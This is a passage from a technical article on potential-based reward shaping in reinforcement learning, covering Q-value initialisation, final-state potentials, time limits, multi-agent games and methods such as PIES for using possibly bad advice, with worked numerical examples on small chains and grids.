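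But most policy-gradient learners already estimate a baseline. If the baseline is accurate, it also shifts by −Φ(s) when the designer adds shaping, so G − b doesn't change on any run. Shaping can then help only if it makes the baseline easier to learn, or if the learner uses something other than the full return.

Many learners train a critic, a second function that estimates the values of states, and use its estimates in place of distant rewards. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) describes a common method of this kind in terms of shaping. The method uses the critic's estimates as potentials and adds up the shaped rewards with a discount factor of γλ instead of γ, where λ is between 0 and 1. The potentials cancel as in the theorem when λ = 1, but only the immediate shaped reward counts when λ = 0.

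In the chain, an agent at B that uses the designer's potentials with λ = 0 receives 2.5 for going right and −2 for going left, whereas without shaping it would receive 0 for both. So it can tell after a single move which way to go, even if it has never reached the goal. But with λ = 0 the shaping rewards no longer cancel completely, and a bad potential can mislead the agent. If the designer had given C a potential of −1, the agent would receive −2.9 for going right from B and −2 for going left, and would learn to turn away from the goal. The theorem's guarantee applies to an agent that maximises the full discounted return, but not to one that learns from truncated estimates, unless these estimates become accurate as training goes on.

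### Potentials as starting values

Klassen describes the grid worlds used in the 1999 paper's experiments. An agent crosses an n by n grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Every step gives a reward of -1, and there is no discounting.

An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so a reasonable guess at the value of a state is Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8, where distance is counted in horizontal and vertical moves. On a 10 by 10 grid, for example, the start is 18 squares from the goal, so its potential is −22.5. Ng and colleagues compared learning without shaping to learning with Φ₀ and with half of Φ₀.

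With Φ₀, a move one square closer to the goal has a reward of 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and a move one square further away has −1.25 − 1 = −2.25. In squares away from the walls, the reward for a random move averages −1, so the reward for trying to move towards the goal averages 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0, and the reward for trying to move away averages −2. When the potential equals the optimal value of each state, the best action has an average shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

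A second grid contained four numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. After the agent completed n of the five subgoals (the four flags and the goal), the potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed. If t is fixed, each flag raises the potential by t/5. The agent can't earn this increase again by returning to a flag, because the state includes the flags it has already collected. A second potential, Φ₁, was a finer estimate. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potentials based on distance and on subgoals can shorten learning substantially.

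*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents that store their Q-values in a table. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros. The second receives only the task reward, but every entry for a state s in its table starts at Φ(s). The paper proves that if both agents go through the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts at every update.

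The first move from B to C in the chain illustrates this. For the agent with shaping, the bracket in the update is 2.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2.5. For the agent without it, the bracket is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Both entries move by the same amount, so the two tables still differ by exactly the potentials. The proof repeats this argument for every step.

The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between the Q-values in a state, as nearly all agents do. Adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state doesn't affect the choices of an agent that takes the action with the highest value, with or without occasional random moves. It also doesn't affect an agent that uses the softmax rule, which gives actions with higher values a greater probability. The two agents are then equally likely to have any given sequence of experiences. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa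 and related methods, including those that use traces, as the bicycle agent does.

With a table of Q-values, potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to starting from different initial values. The designer can write the potentials into the initial table, where Sutton and Barto would prefer such hints to go, and then has no intermediate reward to remove later. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming this equivalence for arbitrary learning rules, for policies that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values, or for neural networks, where one update changes many estimates at once. The equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training.

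A potential that starts the entries too low can slow learning badly, even though it leaves the optimal policy intact. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the entries start below their optimal values, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high, and each action has only one outcome, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions whose values experience has not yet lowered.

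Even with an ideal potential, how quickly an agent learns depends on the initial values in its table. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a 25 by 25 grid, using the optimal values as potentials. Agents whose table entries all started at 1 or at −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 converged quickly, but their performance took much longer to become steady. Changing the starting value by only 0.01, so that it slightly underestimated the value of the optimal actions, removed this delay.

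The reason is that the first update raises an entry only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value. With this potential, the shaped reward is 0 for optimal actions and negative for the rest. If the entries start at 1, the first update lowers even the best action's entry, and the agent has to try every other action before returning to it. If they start at −1, the entry for a slightly bad action may also rise, and the agent then keeps choosing that action if it tried it first. A small step forward can also reduce the agent's reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent leaving a state with potential 5 loses reward unless the potential rises by at least 0.56.

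Müller and Kudenko propose adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state that isn't final. This changes F by a constant on moves between these states, which can make the shaped rewards consistent with the starting values. But final states must keep potential 0, so the reward for ending an episode changes by a different amount. This may push a learner that is still exploring towards any ending or away from all of them.

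The starting values can also determine which of several equally good policies the agent learns, as the bonus at B did in the six-square maze. A high potential at B leaves the two routes from A equally good, but it makes the agent more likely to try B first. If the agent then stops exploring, it may keep to that route.

### Switching the shaping off

Suppose Q-learning has converged on the shaped reward in a world where each action has one outcome, and the designer then switches the shaping off and continues training. Wiewiora does not treat this case, but a short calculation from the shift in the Q-values shows what happens.

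Let Q*(s, a) be the optimal Q-values for the task alone and V*(s) the highest of them in state s. The table holds Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), so the action with the highest entry is still the right one everywhere. But the bracket in the next update is

r + γ[V*(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)] = −F(s, s′),

because r + γV*(s′) equals Q*(s, a). Each entry's first error is therefore the missing shaping reward with its sign reversed, as long as the entries for the next state have not yet changed. Moves towards a higher potential usually had a positive F, so their entries fall at first. Moves back to a lower potential had a negative F, so theirs rise if the agent tries them.

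In the chain, this is enough to make a perfect policy worse for a while. The table below shows an agent's entries after the designer removes the shaping. The agent starts every run at A, always chooses the action with the highest entry, and learns with a step size of 0.1.

| Runs since removal | Right at A | Left at A | Right at B | Right at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
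| 5 | 7.21 | 7.29 | 6.34 | 7.05 |
| 17 | 6.40 | 6.33 | 7.25 | 9.17 |
| 50 | 7.73 | 6.33 | 8.86 | 9.97 |

The entry at C is 5 too low when the shaping stops. It starts to recover at once, but while it recovers, the entries at B and A fall towards values consistent with C's low entry. After five runs, the entry at A is higher for going left than for going right, so the agent moves into the wall. It does this 14 times between the sixth run and the seventeenth. After that it goes straight to the goal again, and its entries for going right approach the correct values of 8.1, 9 and 10.

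The designer can avoid all this by adding Φ(s) to every entry for s when the shaping stops. The table then holds Q*, and every update has an error of zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) uses the same correction to recover the task's optimal policy from shaped Q-values. The correction also works before the table has converged because, by Wiewiora's equivalence, it gives the agent the same table as an agent that started from the potentials and never received any shaping.

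A policy-gradient agent that learns from full returns and has no critic doesn't need this correction, because its average update is the same before and after the switch. If the agent has a critic, the critic's value estimates are too low by Φ(s), like the table's entries, and the agent may learn from misleading comparisons until those estimates recover.

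## Episodes that end: how a final potential can change the best policy

When the shaping rewards of a run cancel, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) for the last state remains. In the chain of four states, this term was zero because the only ending had potential 0. If a designer gives nonzero potentials to the states where runs end, the term stays in the agent's total discounted reward, and its value can differ from one ending to another.

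Suppose an agent stands between two exits, each one move away. The left exit has a reward of 1 and a potential of 0, and the right exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 5. With γ = 0.9, the shaped return is 1 − Φ(start) for going left and 0.9 × 5 − Φ(start) = 4.5 − Φ(start) for going right. The agent learns to go right, even though going left is better for the task. If the designer sets both exits' potentials to 0, the returns become 1 − Φ(start) for left and −Φ(start) for right, so left is better by 1, as it is without shaping.

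Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar example. One exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second exit, which has the lower reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ argues from examples and proofs and did not train agents to test them, but experiments would add little because the preference follows from the arithmetic.

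A potential on a final state has the same effect as adding γΦ to the reward for entering it, so it can change the best policy even when there is only one final state. If the goal in the chain had a potential of −12, the reward for entering it would be 10 − 10.8 = −0.8 before the usual subtraction of Φ(C), and the best policy would be never to reach the goal.

### Which quantity has to be zero

Ng, Harada and Russell left the shaping reward undefined for moves out of a goal state, which is reasonable because the agent never makes such moves. But this doesn't restrict the goal's potential, which affects the shaping reward for the move into the goal. In his doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed setting the shaping reward for that move to zero, but he later found that this also fails.

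Suppose we add one square in front of each exit in the first example, with potential 0 on the left and 5 on the right. If the last move has no shaping reward, going left returns 0.9 − Φ(start) and going right still returns 4.5 − Φ(start), because the potential of the square before the exit is added to the return and never subtracted. If the exit has a potential of 0, the last move on the right has a shaping reward of −5, and the return for going right falls to −Φ(start).

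A designer who writes the potential by hand can set it to 0 at every ending. Bahrpeyma points out that if a neural network learns the potential, the designer has to impose this condition explicitly, because training doesn't guarantee it.

Without discounting, the condition is slightly weaker. Grześ shows that all final states may then share any potential C, since C adds the same amount to the return of every run that ends. With discounting, a shared potential can change the policy because the agent receives more of it by finishing early. Suppose a near exit takes one move and gives a reward of 1, and a far exit takes three moves and gives a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, the far exit is better, with a return of 1.62 against 1. A potential of 5 at both exits adds 4.5 to the near one and about 3.65 to the far one, so the near exit becomes better, with 5.5 against 5.27.

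The same problem arises when a designer adds a constant to every reward. Müller and Kudenko show that adding c is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), except on the move that ends the episode. In the six-square maze, adding 1 to every reward gives the direct route a return of 3.52 and pacing between A and B forever a return of 10. The equivalent potential is −10 everywhere except at the goal, where it has to be 0, so the last move should earn an extra 10 instead of an extra 1. This compensates the agent for all the later added rewards it gives up by finishing.

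### What the condition costs

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, shaping adds the same total to every run from a given start, including runs that fail. Suppose a run in the chain stops at C after two moves. The first move earns a shaping reward of 1.8, and the second earns −2 because C is final, so the discounted total is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. An agent that spends both moves pushing against the wall at A also gets 0. A learner that compares only full returns therefore gets no signal that the first run came closer to the goal.

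*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives this as a reason to drop the condition and leave potentials on final states. The shaping then has a stronger effect on learning speed, but the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. The designer is left with an ordinary intermediate reward and still has to find a way to remove its influence.

In the R-max algorithm, the leftover term can be useful. R-max learns a model of its world and plans within it. It assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to an imaginary state of the highest possible value, which encourages it to explore. A planned run ends when it reaches something unknown. Grześ shows that the potentials of known states cancel and so have no effect on the plan, while the potential of the unknown state at the end can steer exploration. Any non-negative potential there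 preserves the optimism that R-max's guarantees depend on. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov had earlier required the potential to be at least as high as the state's optimal value. Once the agent knows a state, its potential cancels like the others, so the designer doesn't have to remove it. The task's real final states still need potential 0.

### When a time limit ends the run

Training runs often stop after a fixed number of steps, so any state can be the last one. Grześ applies the zero condition to each run separately, so a state has potential 0 if the run ends there and its ordinary potential otherwise. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, describe this as a time-dependent potential that drops to zero at the last step.

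This is right if the time limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts two minutes. The agent can't earn anything afterwards, and it needs to know how much time is left because the best action may depend on it. But often the limit is only there to move the agent to a new starting position, and the designer wants a policy that would work indefinitely. For this case, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends that the learner not treat the last state as final. It should add that state's estimated value to the return, as it would in the middle of a run. Using an estimate this way is called bootstrapping.

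Bootstrapping changes what the final potential should be. A learner trained on shaped rewards estimates the value of a state as V(s) − Φ(s), which already subtracts the potential. If the designer also sets the final potential to 0, this removes the potential a second time. The table shows this for the chain when a time limit stops a run just after the move from B to C and the estimates are otherwise correct. The target is the value towards which the learner adjusts its estimate for going right at B.

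| Potential at C | Value after C | Shaping reward | Discounted value added | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | estimated | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 0 | zero | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | estimated | −2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | zero | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The target of 7 is correct if the run would have continued, and −2 is correct if the task really ends there. The other two combinations both give 2.5, which is wrong in either case. They match only because C's potential is half its value. When the task continues, going left at B has a shaped Q-value of 5.29, so repeated targets of 2.5 could turn the agent away from the goal. A designer should therefore keep both the potential and the later value if the run would have continued, and set both to zero if the task ends there.

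Müller and Kudenko state that the potential must be zero when a time limit cuts off an episode. This is true only if the learner treats the cutoff as the end of the episode instead of bootstrapping from the estimated value of the last state.

How the learner treats the time limit can matter a good deal even without a potential. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) examined simulated walking robots whose episodes stop after 1,000 steps by default. Some episodes, such as those of the four-legged Ant, also end when the robot falls. Bootstrapping at the time limit improved results significantly, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more readily.

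### Discount factors and the size of potentials

The cancellation also requires the γ in the shaping formula to be the learner's own discount factor, as Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, specify. If the designer uses a different factor γ′, the reward is

γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is correct shaping. At every step, the remainder rewards the agent for entering a state with a high potential if γ′ is greater than γ, and penalizes it if γ′ is less than γ. The plain difference of potentials, which gave the agent a net reward for the round trip between A and B, has γ′ = 1, so with γ = 0.9 its remainder is a tenth of the potential of each state the agent enters.

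Leaving the discount factor out of the shaping reward can change the best policy if the potentials are large enough. With potentials of 2 at B and 5 at C, the agent in the chain still does best by entering the goal. With potentials of 6 and 15, entering the goal from C returns 10 − 15 = −5, while pacing between C and B forever returns about −4.74, so the agent does better by never finishing. With the discount factor included, pacing would return −15 and entering the goal would still be best.

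In tasks without discounting, γ = 1 and γᵀ never shrinks. If an agent in the chain paces between B and C, its running total of shaping rewards keeps alternating between 3 and 0. Klassen's University of Toronto slides therefore also assume that there is a state the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing more, and that every policy reaches this state with probability 1. The chain breaks the second assumption because the agent can pace forever.

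Even with discounting, a potential that grows fast enough can change the best policy in a run that never ends, which is why *Calculus on MDPs* requires the potential to be bounded. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an endless corridor has squares numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a potential of (1/0.9)ⁿ at square n. An agent that always walks right gets a shaping reward of 0 at every step, while an agent that stands still at square 0 loses 0.1 per step, or 1 in total after discounting. If the task gives a reward of 0.05 per step for standing still, worth 0.5 in total, shaping makes the agent keep walking instead. A potential of n is safe in the same corridor, although it has no upper bound, because 0.9ⁿ × n shrinks to zero.

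### Several agents learning at once

When several agents learn in the same world, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so there may be no single set of optimal policies to preserve. The usual replacement is the set of Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy.

Devlin and Kudenko prove that potential-based shaping preserves this set. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary task, and shaping lowers all its possible returns by the same Φ(s₀), so its best responses stay the same. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi prove this in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2011), with a separate potential for each agent, set to 0 at final states. They also prove the converse, that an added reward of any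 other form changes the equilibrium in some game.

However, a game can have several equilibria, and some may be better than others. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learning agents on Boutilier's coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which ends with a reward of 9, and a risky one, where each agent then picks action a or b. The reward is 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky route and matching on either action. Mismatching isn't, because the first agent would do better on the safe route.

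Devlin and Kudenko ran 100 training runs of 100,000 episodes for each kind of reward. Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72 per cent of the time. With potentials of 5 at the start, 10 on the risky route and 15 at the state for matching, they always learned to match. When the 15 was at the state for mismatching instead, they never learned to match and settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, while agents without shaping took 29,000 to settle. The bad potential probably led them to mismatch early on, so the first agent learned to avoid the risky route before the pair had learned to coordinate.

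Removing the shaping afterwards would give neither agent a reason to leave the safe route, since neither gains by changing its policy alone. In the six-square maze, the agent was left with a different but equally good route after the bonus was removed. Here the agents would be left with 9 instead of 10, even though the shaping met every condition of the theorem. Shaping can also help, and its influence can spread to agents that receive none. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008), cited by Devlin and Kudenko, describes a shaped agent that led an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

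Other agents received bonuses that were not potential-based, including 30 for mismatching, and learned to mismatch. Devlin and Kudenko contrast them with the agents that had the bad potential, but the added rewards differed in size as well as form. A plain bonus of 15 would have raised the reward for mismatching only to 5, which is less than the 9 for the safe route, whereas a bonus of 30 raised it to 20.

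The terminal condition applies to these games too. Grześ considers the same game with episodes that end as soon as the agents reach a rewarded state, and assigns a large potential M to the state they reach by mismatching. The episode ends before M is subtracted, so without discounting, any M above 20 makes mismatching worth more than matching and creates an equilibrium that the original game does not have. Setting that final potential to 0 removes the extra equilibrium.

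## Arbitrary advice: a conversion that failed and a fading method that replaced it

A potential assigns a number to each state, but people often have advice about actions. Someone watching an agent cross a grid may think "going right is good here" without knowing what number to give each square. A bonus for the recommended action is easy to write, but the agent may collect it by moving in a loop, as the bicycle-riding agent did. Writing the advice as a potential prevents the agent from gaining extra reward this way, but may not preserve the advice.

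*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes how an expert's advice can be lost when it is used directly as a potential. Suppose the expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second, then without discounting the shaping reward for the move is 1 − 1 = 0, so the move gets no encouragement. To prevent this, the expert would have to know which states lead to which.

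Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore proposed a method that builds a potential from the plain bonus during training. It relies on two extensions of the theorem, to potentials that change and to potentials that depend on actions.

### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential change while the agent learns. For a move from s to s′, the shaping reward is

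F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where Φₖ is the potential at the moment the agent arrived in s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the potential at the moment it arrived in s′. The discounted rewards cancel as they do for a fixed potential, leaving −Φₖ(s) from step k onwards, so the best action stays the best.

The timing matters because the agent has to lose exactly what it gained. Suppose B in the chain of four states has a potential of 2 when the agent arrives from A, which earns the agent 1.8. While the agent is at B, the designer lowers B's potential to 0. If the agent still loses 2 on leaving, the discounted loss is 1.8, which cancels the gain. If the program uses the new potential, the agent loses nothing and keeps the 1.8.

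Many learners store past moves and learn from them again later, which makes it easy to mix old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma warns against recomputing the potential of s′ with the latest values while keeping the old potential of s. Recomputing both gives ordinary fixed shaping until the potential next changes, but each change slightly alters the learner's reward. The earlier conditions on bounded and final potentials still apply. Bahrpeyma adds that if the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee covers a larger decision problem whose states include those estimates, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

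Researchers had assumed that an agent could not settle on a policy until its reward stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that kept changing. Their agent had to find a 41-step route through a maze, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potential lay between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, so states further from the goal tended to have higher potentials. Agents in both conditions learned the 41-step route within 1,000 episodes, though more slowly than agents without shaping.

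Each draw in this test was independent, so every state's potential kept the same average throughout. The shaping resembled a fixed potential with added noise, which is probably easier to learn from than a potential that drifts as the agent's behaviour changes.

### Potentials for actions

In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had already extended potentials from states to actions. If the agent takes a in s and then a′ in s′, the shaping reward is

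F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The sum now reduces to −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. Each action's Q-value falls by that action's potential, which can reverse the actions' ranking.

At A in the chain, going right has a Q-value of 8.1 and going left has 7.29. Suppose an adviser recommends going right at A by giving that action a potential of 2 and every other action a potential of 0. If the agent otherwise plays optimally, the shaped Q-values at A are 6.1 for right and 7.29 for left. An agent that takes the action with the higher shaped value goes left, even though going right is better for the task and is what the adviser recommended.

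To fix this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing an action and takes the one with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). At A, this restores the values 8.1 and 7.29. The potential can still affect what the agent learns along the way, but it no longer affects which action is best once the values are correct.

### Learning a potential from the advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from an arbitrary bonus R†(s, a) that expresses the advice. Besides its Q-table, the agent keeps a second table Φ(s, a), which it updates by Sarsa's rule with the sign of the bonus reversed:

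Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ].

At each step, the agent uses the current entries of this table as its changing potential. Once the table has converged, the bracketed term averages zero, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the original bonus R†(s, a) on average. For example, if the advice gives a bonus of 1 at every step of an endless run and γ is 0.9, the entries converge to −10 and the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

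The paper claims that this doesn't change the optimal policy. In its proof, the shaping rewards are summed from the start of training, leaving only the initial potential Φ₀(s, a). If the second table starts at zero, there is apparently nothing to add back, so the agent can choose actions by its Q-values alone.

The first experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with a reward only at the goal in the bottom right corner. The advice gave a reward of 1 for every attempt to move right or down. Agents that received this advice as a plain bonus got worse over 100 episodes because they found a loop of rewarded moves and stopped heading for the goal. Agents with the converted advice learned considerably faster than agents with no advice.

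In the second experiment, the agent balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. An episode ended when the pole fell or after 10,000 steps, and the task reward was a penalty for a fall. The advice was a reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table gives the average number of steps per episode over the last tenth of training, first with each method's best discount factor and then with the same factor for all methods.

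| Added reward | Best discount factor for each method | Discount factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Plain bonus | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Bonus used directly as a potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Converted advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The converted advice gave the best results in both columns. The plain bonus also did fairly well, because an agent has to keep the pole up to keep collecting it, and keeping the pole up is the task. The advice was sensible in both experiments, so neither tested whether the agent could ignore wrong advice.

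### Where the proof fails

The conversion is meant to produce a shaping reward that equals the bonus on average and leaves the best policy unchanged. These goals conflict, because an agent that keeps training with this shaping reward receives the same average reward as an agent given the plain bonus. A bonus that can change the best policy should therefore still be able to change it after the conversion.

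*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, which Behboudian and colleagues published in 2020 and as a journal article in 2022, traces the error to the time index of the potential. When the agent is in state s at step t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the second table as it stands at that step. To recover the task's best action, the agent therefore has to maximise Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a). The initial potential Φ₀ is the right correction only for the first action of training, because later updates from the advice make the table's entries differ between actions, even if they all started at zero. Devlin and Kudenko's changing potentials avoid this problem because they depend only on the state and so lower all of a state's Q-values equally.

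Behboudian and colleagues' counterexample uses a two-by-two grid. Entering the goal earns 1, the discount factor is 0.3, and the advice pays a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can enter it for a return of 1, or step back and forth indefinitely, collecting the bonus on every second move, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10. The best policy under the plain bonus is therefore never to enter the goal, and the same is true under the converted reward once the second table has converged.

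In results averaged over 50 runs, agents with the converted advice did not converge to the shortest route. Raising their initial share of random actions from 10 per cent to 30 or 50 per cent still left them with suboptimal policies. Agents that added Φₜ back found the shortest route, as did agents without advice.

The converted advice nevertheless worked on the larger grid, where the plain bonus trapped the agent. One possible reason is that the converted reward starts at zero and approaches the bonus only as the agent learns the second table. Harutyunyan and colleagues also reduced the step size for the Q-values during training, so those values may have become nearly fixed before the advice could dominate them.

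Adding Φₜ back restores the optimal policy, but the advice no longer helps. When Behboudian and colleagues repeated the small experiment with a bonus for moving towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents without advice. The first update shows why. Suppose both tables hold zeros, the agent takes a recommended action with a bonus of 1, and β is 0.1. The action's entry in the second table falls to −0.1, while the shaping reward, which uses the earlier entry, is still 0. If the move earns no task reward either, the Q-value stays at 0. The corrected value Q + Φ is then −0.1, below the 0 of the untried actions, so the agent avoids the recommended action.

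This delay in the updates shrinks as the values in the second table settle. By then, however, the correction cancels the shaping completely, so good advice cannot help. Without the correction, the agent learns faster from good advice but can end up with the wrong policy if the advice is bad.

### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues propose policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) as a replacement. It uses the same two tables, but the Q-table learns from the task reward alone by ordinary Sarsa. The second table learns from the advice as in the conversion, so −Φ(s, a) is the discounted advice the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then follows its current policy.

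The tables meet only when the agent chooses an action. Apart from occasional random moves, it takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where the minus sign turns the reversed advice back into encouragement. The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. With C = 50, the advice has no direct influence after 50 episodes.

Learning a value from the advice lets the agent account for future bonuses as well as the immediate one. An agent that considered only the immediate bonus would ignore a move that earns nothing now but leads to several recommended moves. Learning a value also gives bad advice more influence, because the agent can plan to keep collecting its bonuses.

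In the four-square grid, an agent next to the goal can finish for a task return of 1 or pace for an advice return of about 1.10. If both tables were fully learned, it would prefer pacing only while ξ was above 0.91. In real training, the advice can dominate for longer because the Q-values near the goal stay at zero until the agent has reached it.

When ξ reaches zero, there is no shaping reward to subtract from the Q-table. This avoids the temporary collapse in the chain, where switching off a converged shaping reward made a perfect agent walk into the wall. The advice can still affect the Q-table, though, because Sarsa learns from the actions the agent takes. Bad advice can leave low estimates even for good actions, which further learning has to correct.

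The guarantee comes from Sarsa's convergence results, which allow any starting values. Once ξ reaches zero, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa agent, and the values already in its table act as starting values. These results also require bounded rewards and the same conditions on step sizes and exploration as Q-learning, with the rate of random choices falling to zero only gradually. An agent that stops exploring before ξ reaches zero may therefore keep choosing poor actions.

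The policy may be suboptimal for the task whenever ξ is above zero, so the method is policy-invariant only in the limit. Bahrpeyma therefore lists its guarantee as recovering the original solution in the limit, and ranks this below preserving the optimal policies exactly.

### How PIES did with good and bad advice

Behboudian and colleagues tested both kinds of advice in the grid of four squares, averaging results over 50 runs. PIES agents found the shortest route despite bad advice, and good advice helped them learn faster than agents given none. The gain was small because this task takes only a few episodes to learn anyway.

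The improvement was clearer in two larger tasks with good advice, the 20 by 20 grid and a version of the cart task that ends after 200 steps. In each, PIES agents learned faster than both plain Sarsa agents and agents with the corrected conversion.

The experimenters chose how quickly the advice faded separately for each case, which favours PIES. In the small grid they tried C = 5, 10, 20 and 50. The best setting was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad advice, so the bad advice influenced the agents for only five episodes. In the larger tasks, the best settings were 100 episodes for the grid and 200 for the cart.

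A designer who knew the advice was bad would leave it out. A designer who doesn't know has to pick one value of C, and the experiments don't show how much time an agent loses when bad advice fades at the speed suited to good advice. They also don't test bad advice in the larger tasks. The convergence argument covers these cases but doesn't estimate how long recovery takes.

### Learning the weight from the task return

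Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let training decide how much to trust the advice. Their agent receives

task reward + z(s, a) × f(s, a),

where f is the given shaping reward and z is an adjustable weight that can differ between states and actions. Training alternates between two steps. First the policy improves on this weighted sum. Then the weights change in the direction that raises the task return of the resulting policy.

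The second step is difficult because the weights affect the task return only through the policy. One of the three versions that Hu and colleagues tried calculates how slightly different weights would have changed the last policy update. Suppose the agent in the chain is at C, where it goes right or left with equal probability, and a bad adviser penalizes it by 0.1 for going right. If z is the weight on this advice, a move right changes the policy parameter by the step size times 0.5 × (10 − 0.1z), so a larger z makes going right slightly less likely. Since going right is better for the task, the method lowers z. If z falls below zero, the penalty becomes a bonus.

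A second version also traces the influence of the weights through all earlier policy updates. The third feeds the weights to the policy as an input, so that their effect on its choices is easier to calculate.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on the cart and pole, using PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. With a helpful shaping reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction of the lean, agents that chose between two fixed pushes lasted almost 200 steps, compared with 170 for PPO alone. When the agents could also choose the strength of the push, the average weight on the shaping reward rose from 1 to 1.5 in one version of the method and to 1.8 in another.

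They then replaced this with a penalty of 0.1 for reducing the pole's lean. Agents performed badly throughout training whether they received the penalty directly or through Harutyunyan and colleagues' conversion. The second result is further evidence that the conversion doesn't protect against bad advice. With variable pushes, two of the three versions with learned weights reached about 180 steps, close to PPO alone, and the third reached 130. With fixed pushes, the first two did better than PPO alone. The learned weights were negative, which turned the penalty into a useful reward for reducing the lean.

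However, reversing the penalty takes time. When the experimenters trained new policies with the weights already learned, these policies improved faster and ended up better than PPO's. With shaping rewards drawn at random between −1 and 1, the best results were about 170 steps with variable pushes and 150 with fixed ones. The 150 is below the 170 that PPO had reached without any shaping reward, so the method did not fully neutralise meaningless advice.

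Most of these tests did not need a separate weight for each state. When the advice was consistently good or consistently bad, the agent learned faster and better with a single weight for the whole task than with the full method, because it only had to learn whether to follow the advice or do the opposite. Separate weights helped when the advice was good for a pole leaning right and bad for one leaning left.

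Unlike PIES, the method has no schedule for removing the intermediate reward. A helpful reward may have more weight at the end of training than at the start, in which case the final policy has learned from a mixture of the two rewards. Hu and colleagues' theorem gives the gradient for adjusting the weights but doesn't imply that the optimal policies stay the same. Bahrpeyma lists the method among those that use task performance to select or suppress shaping without a theorem that the optimum stays the same.

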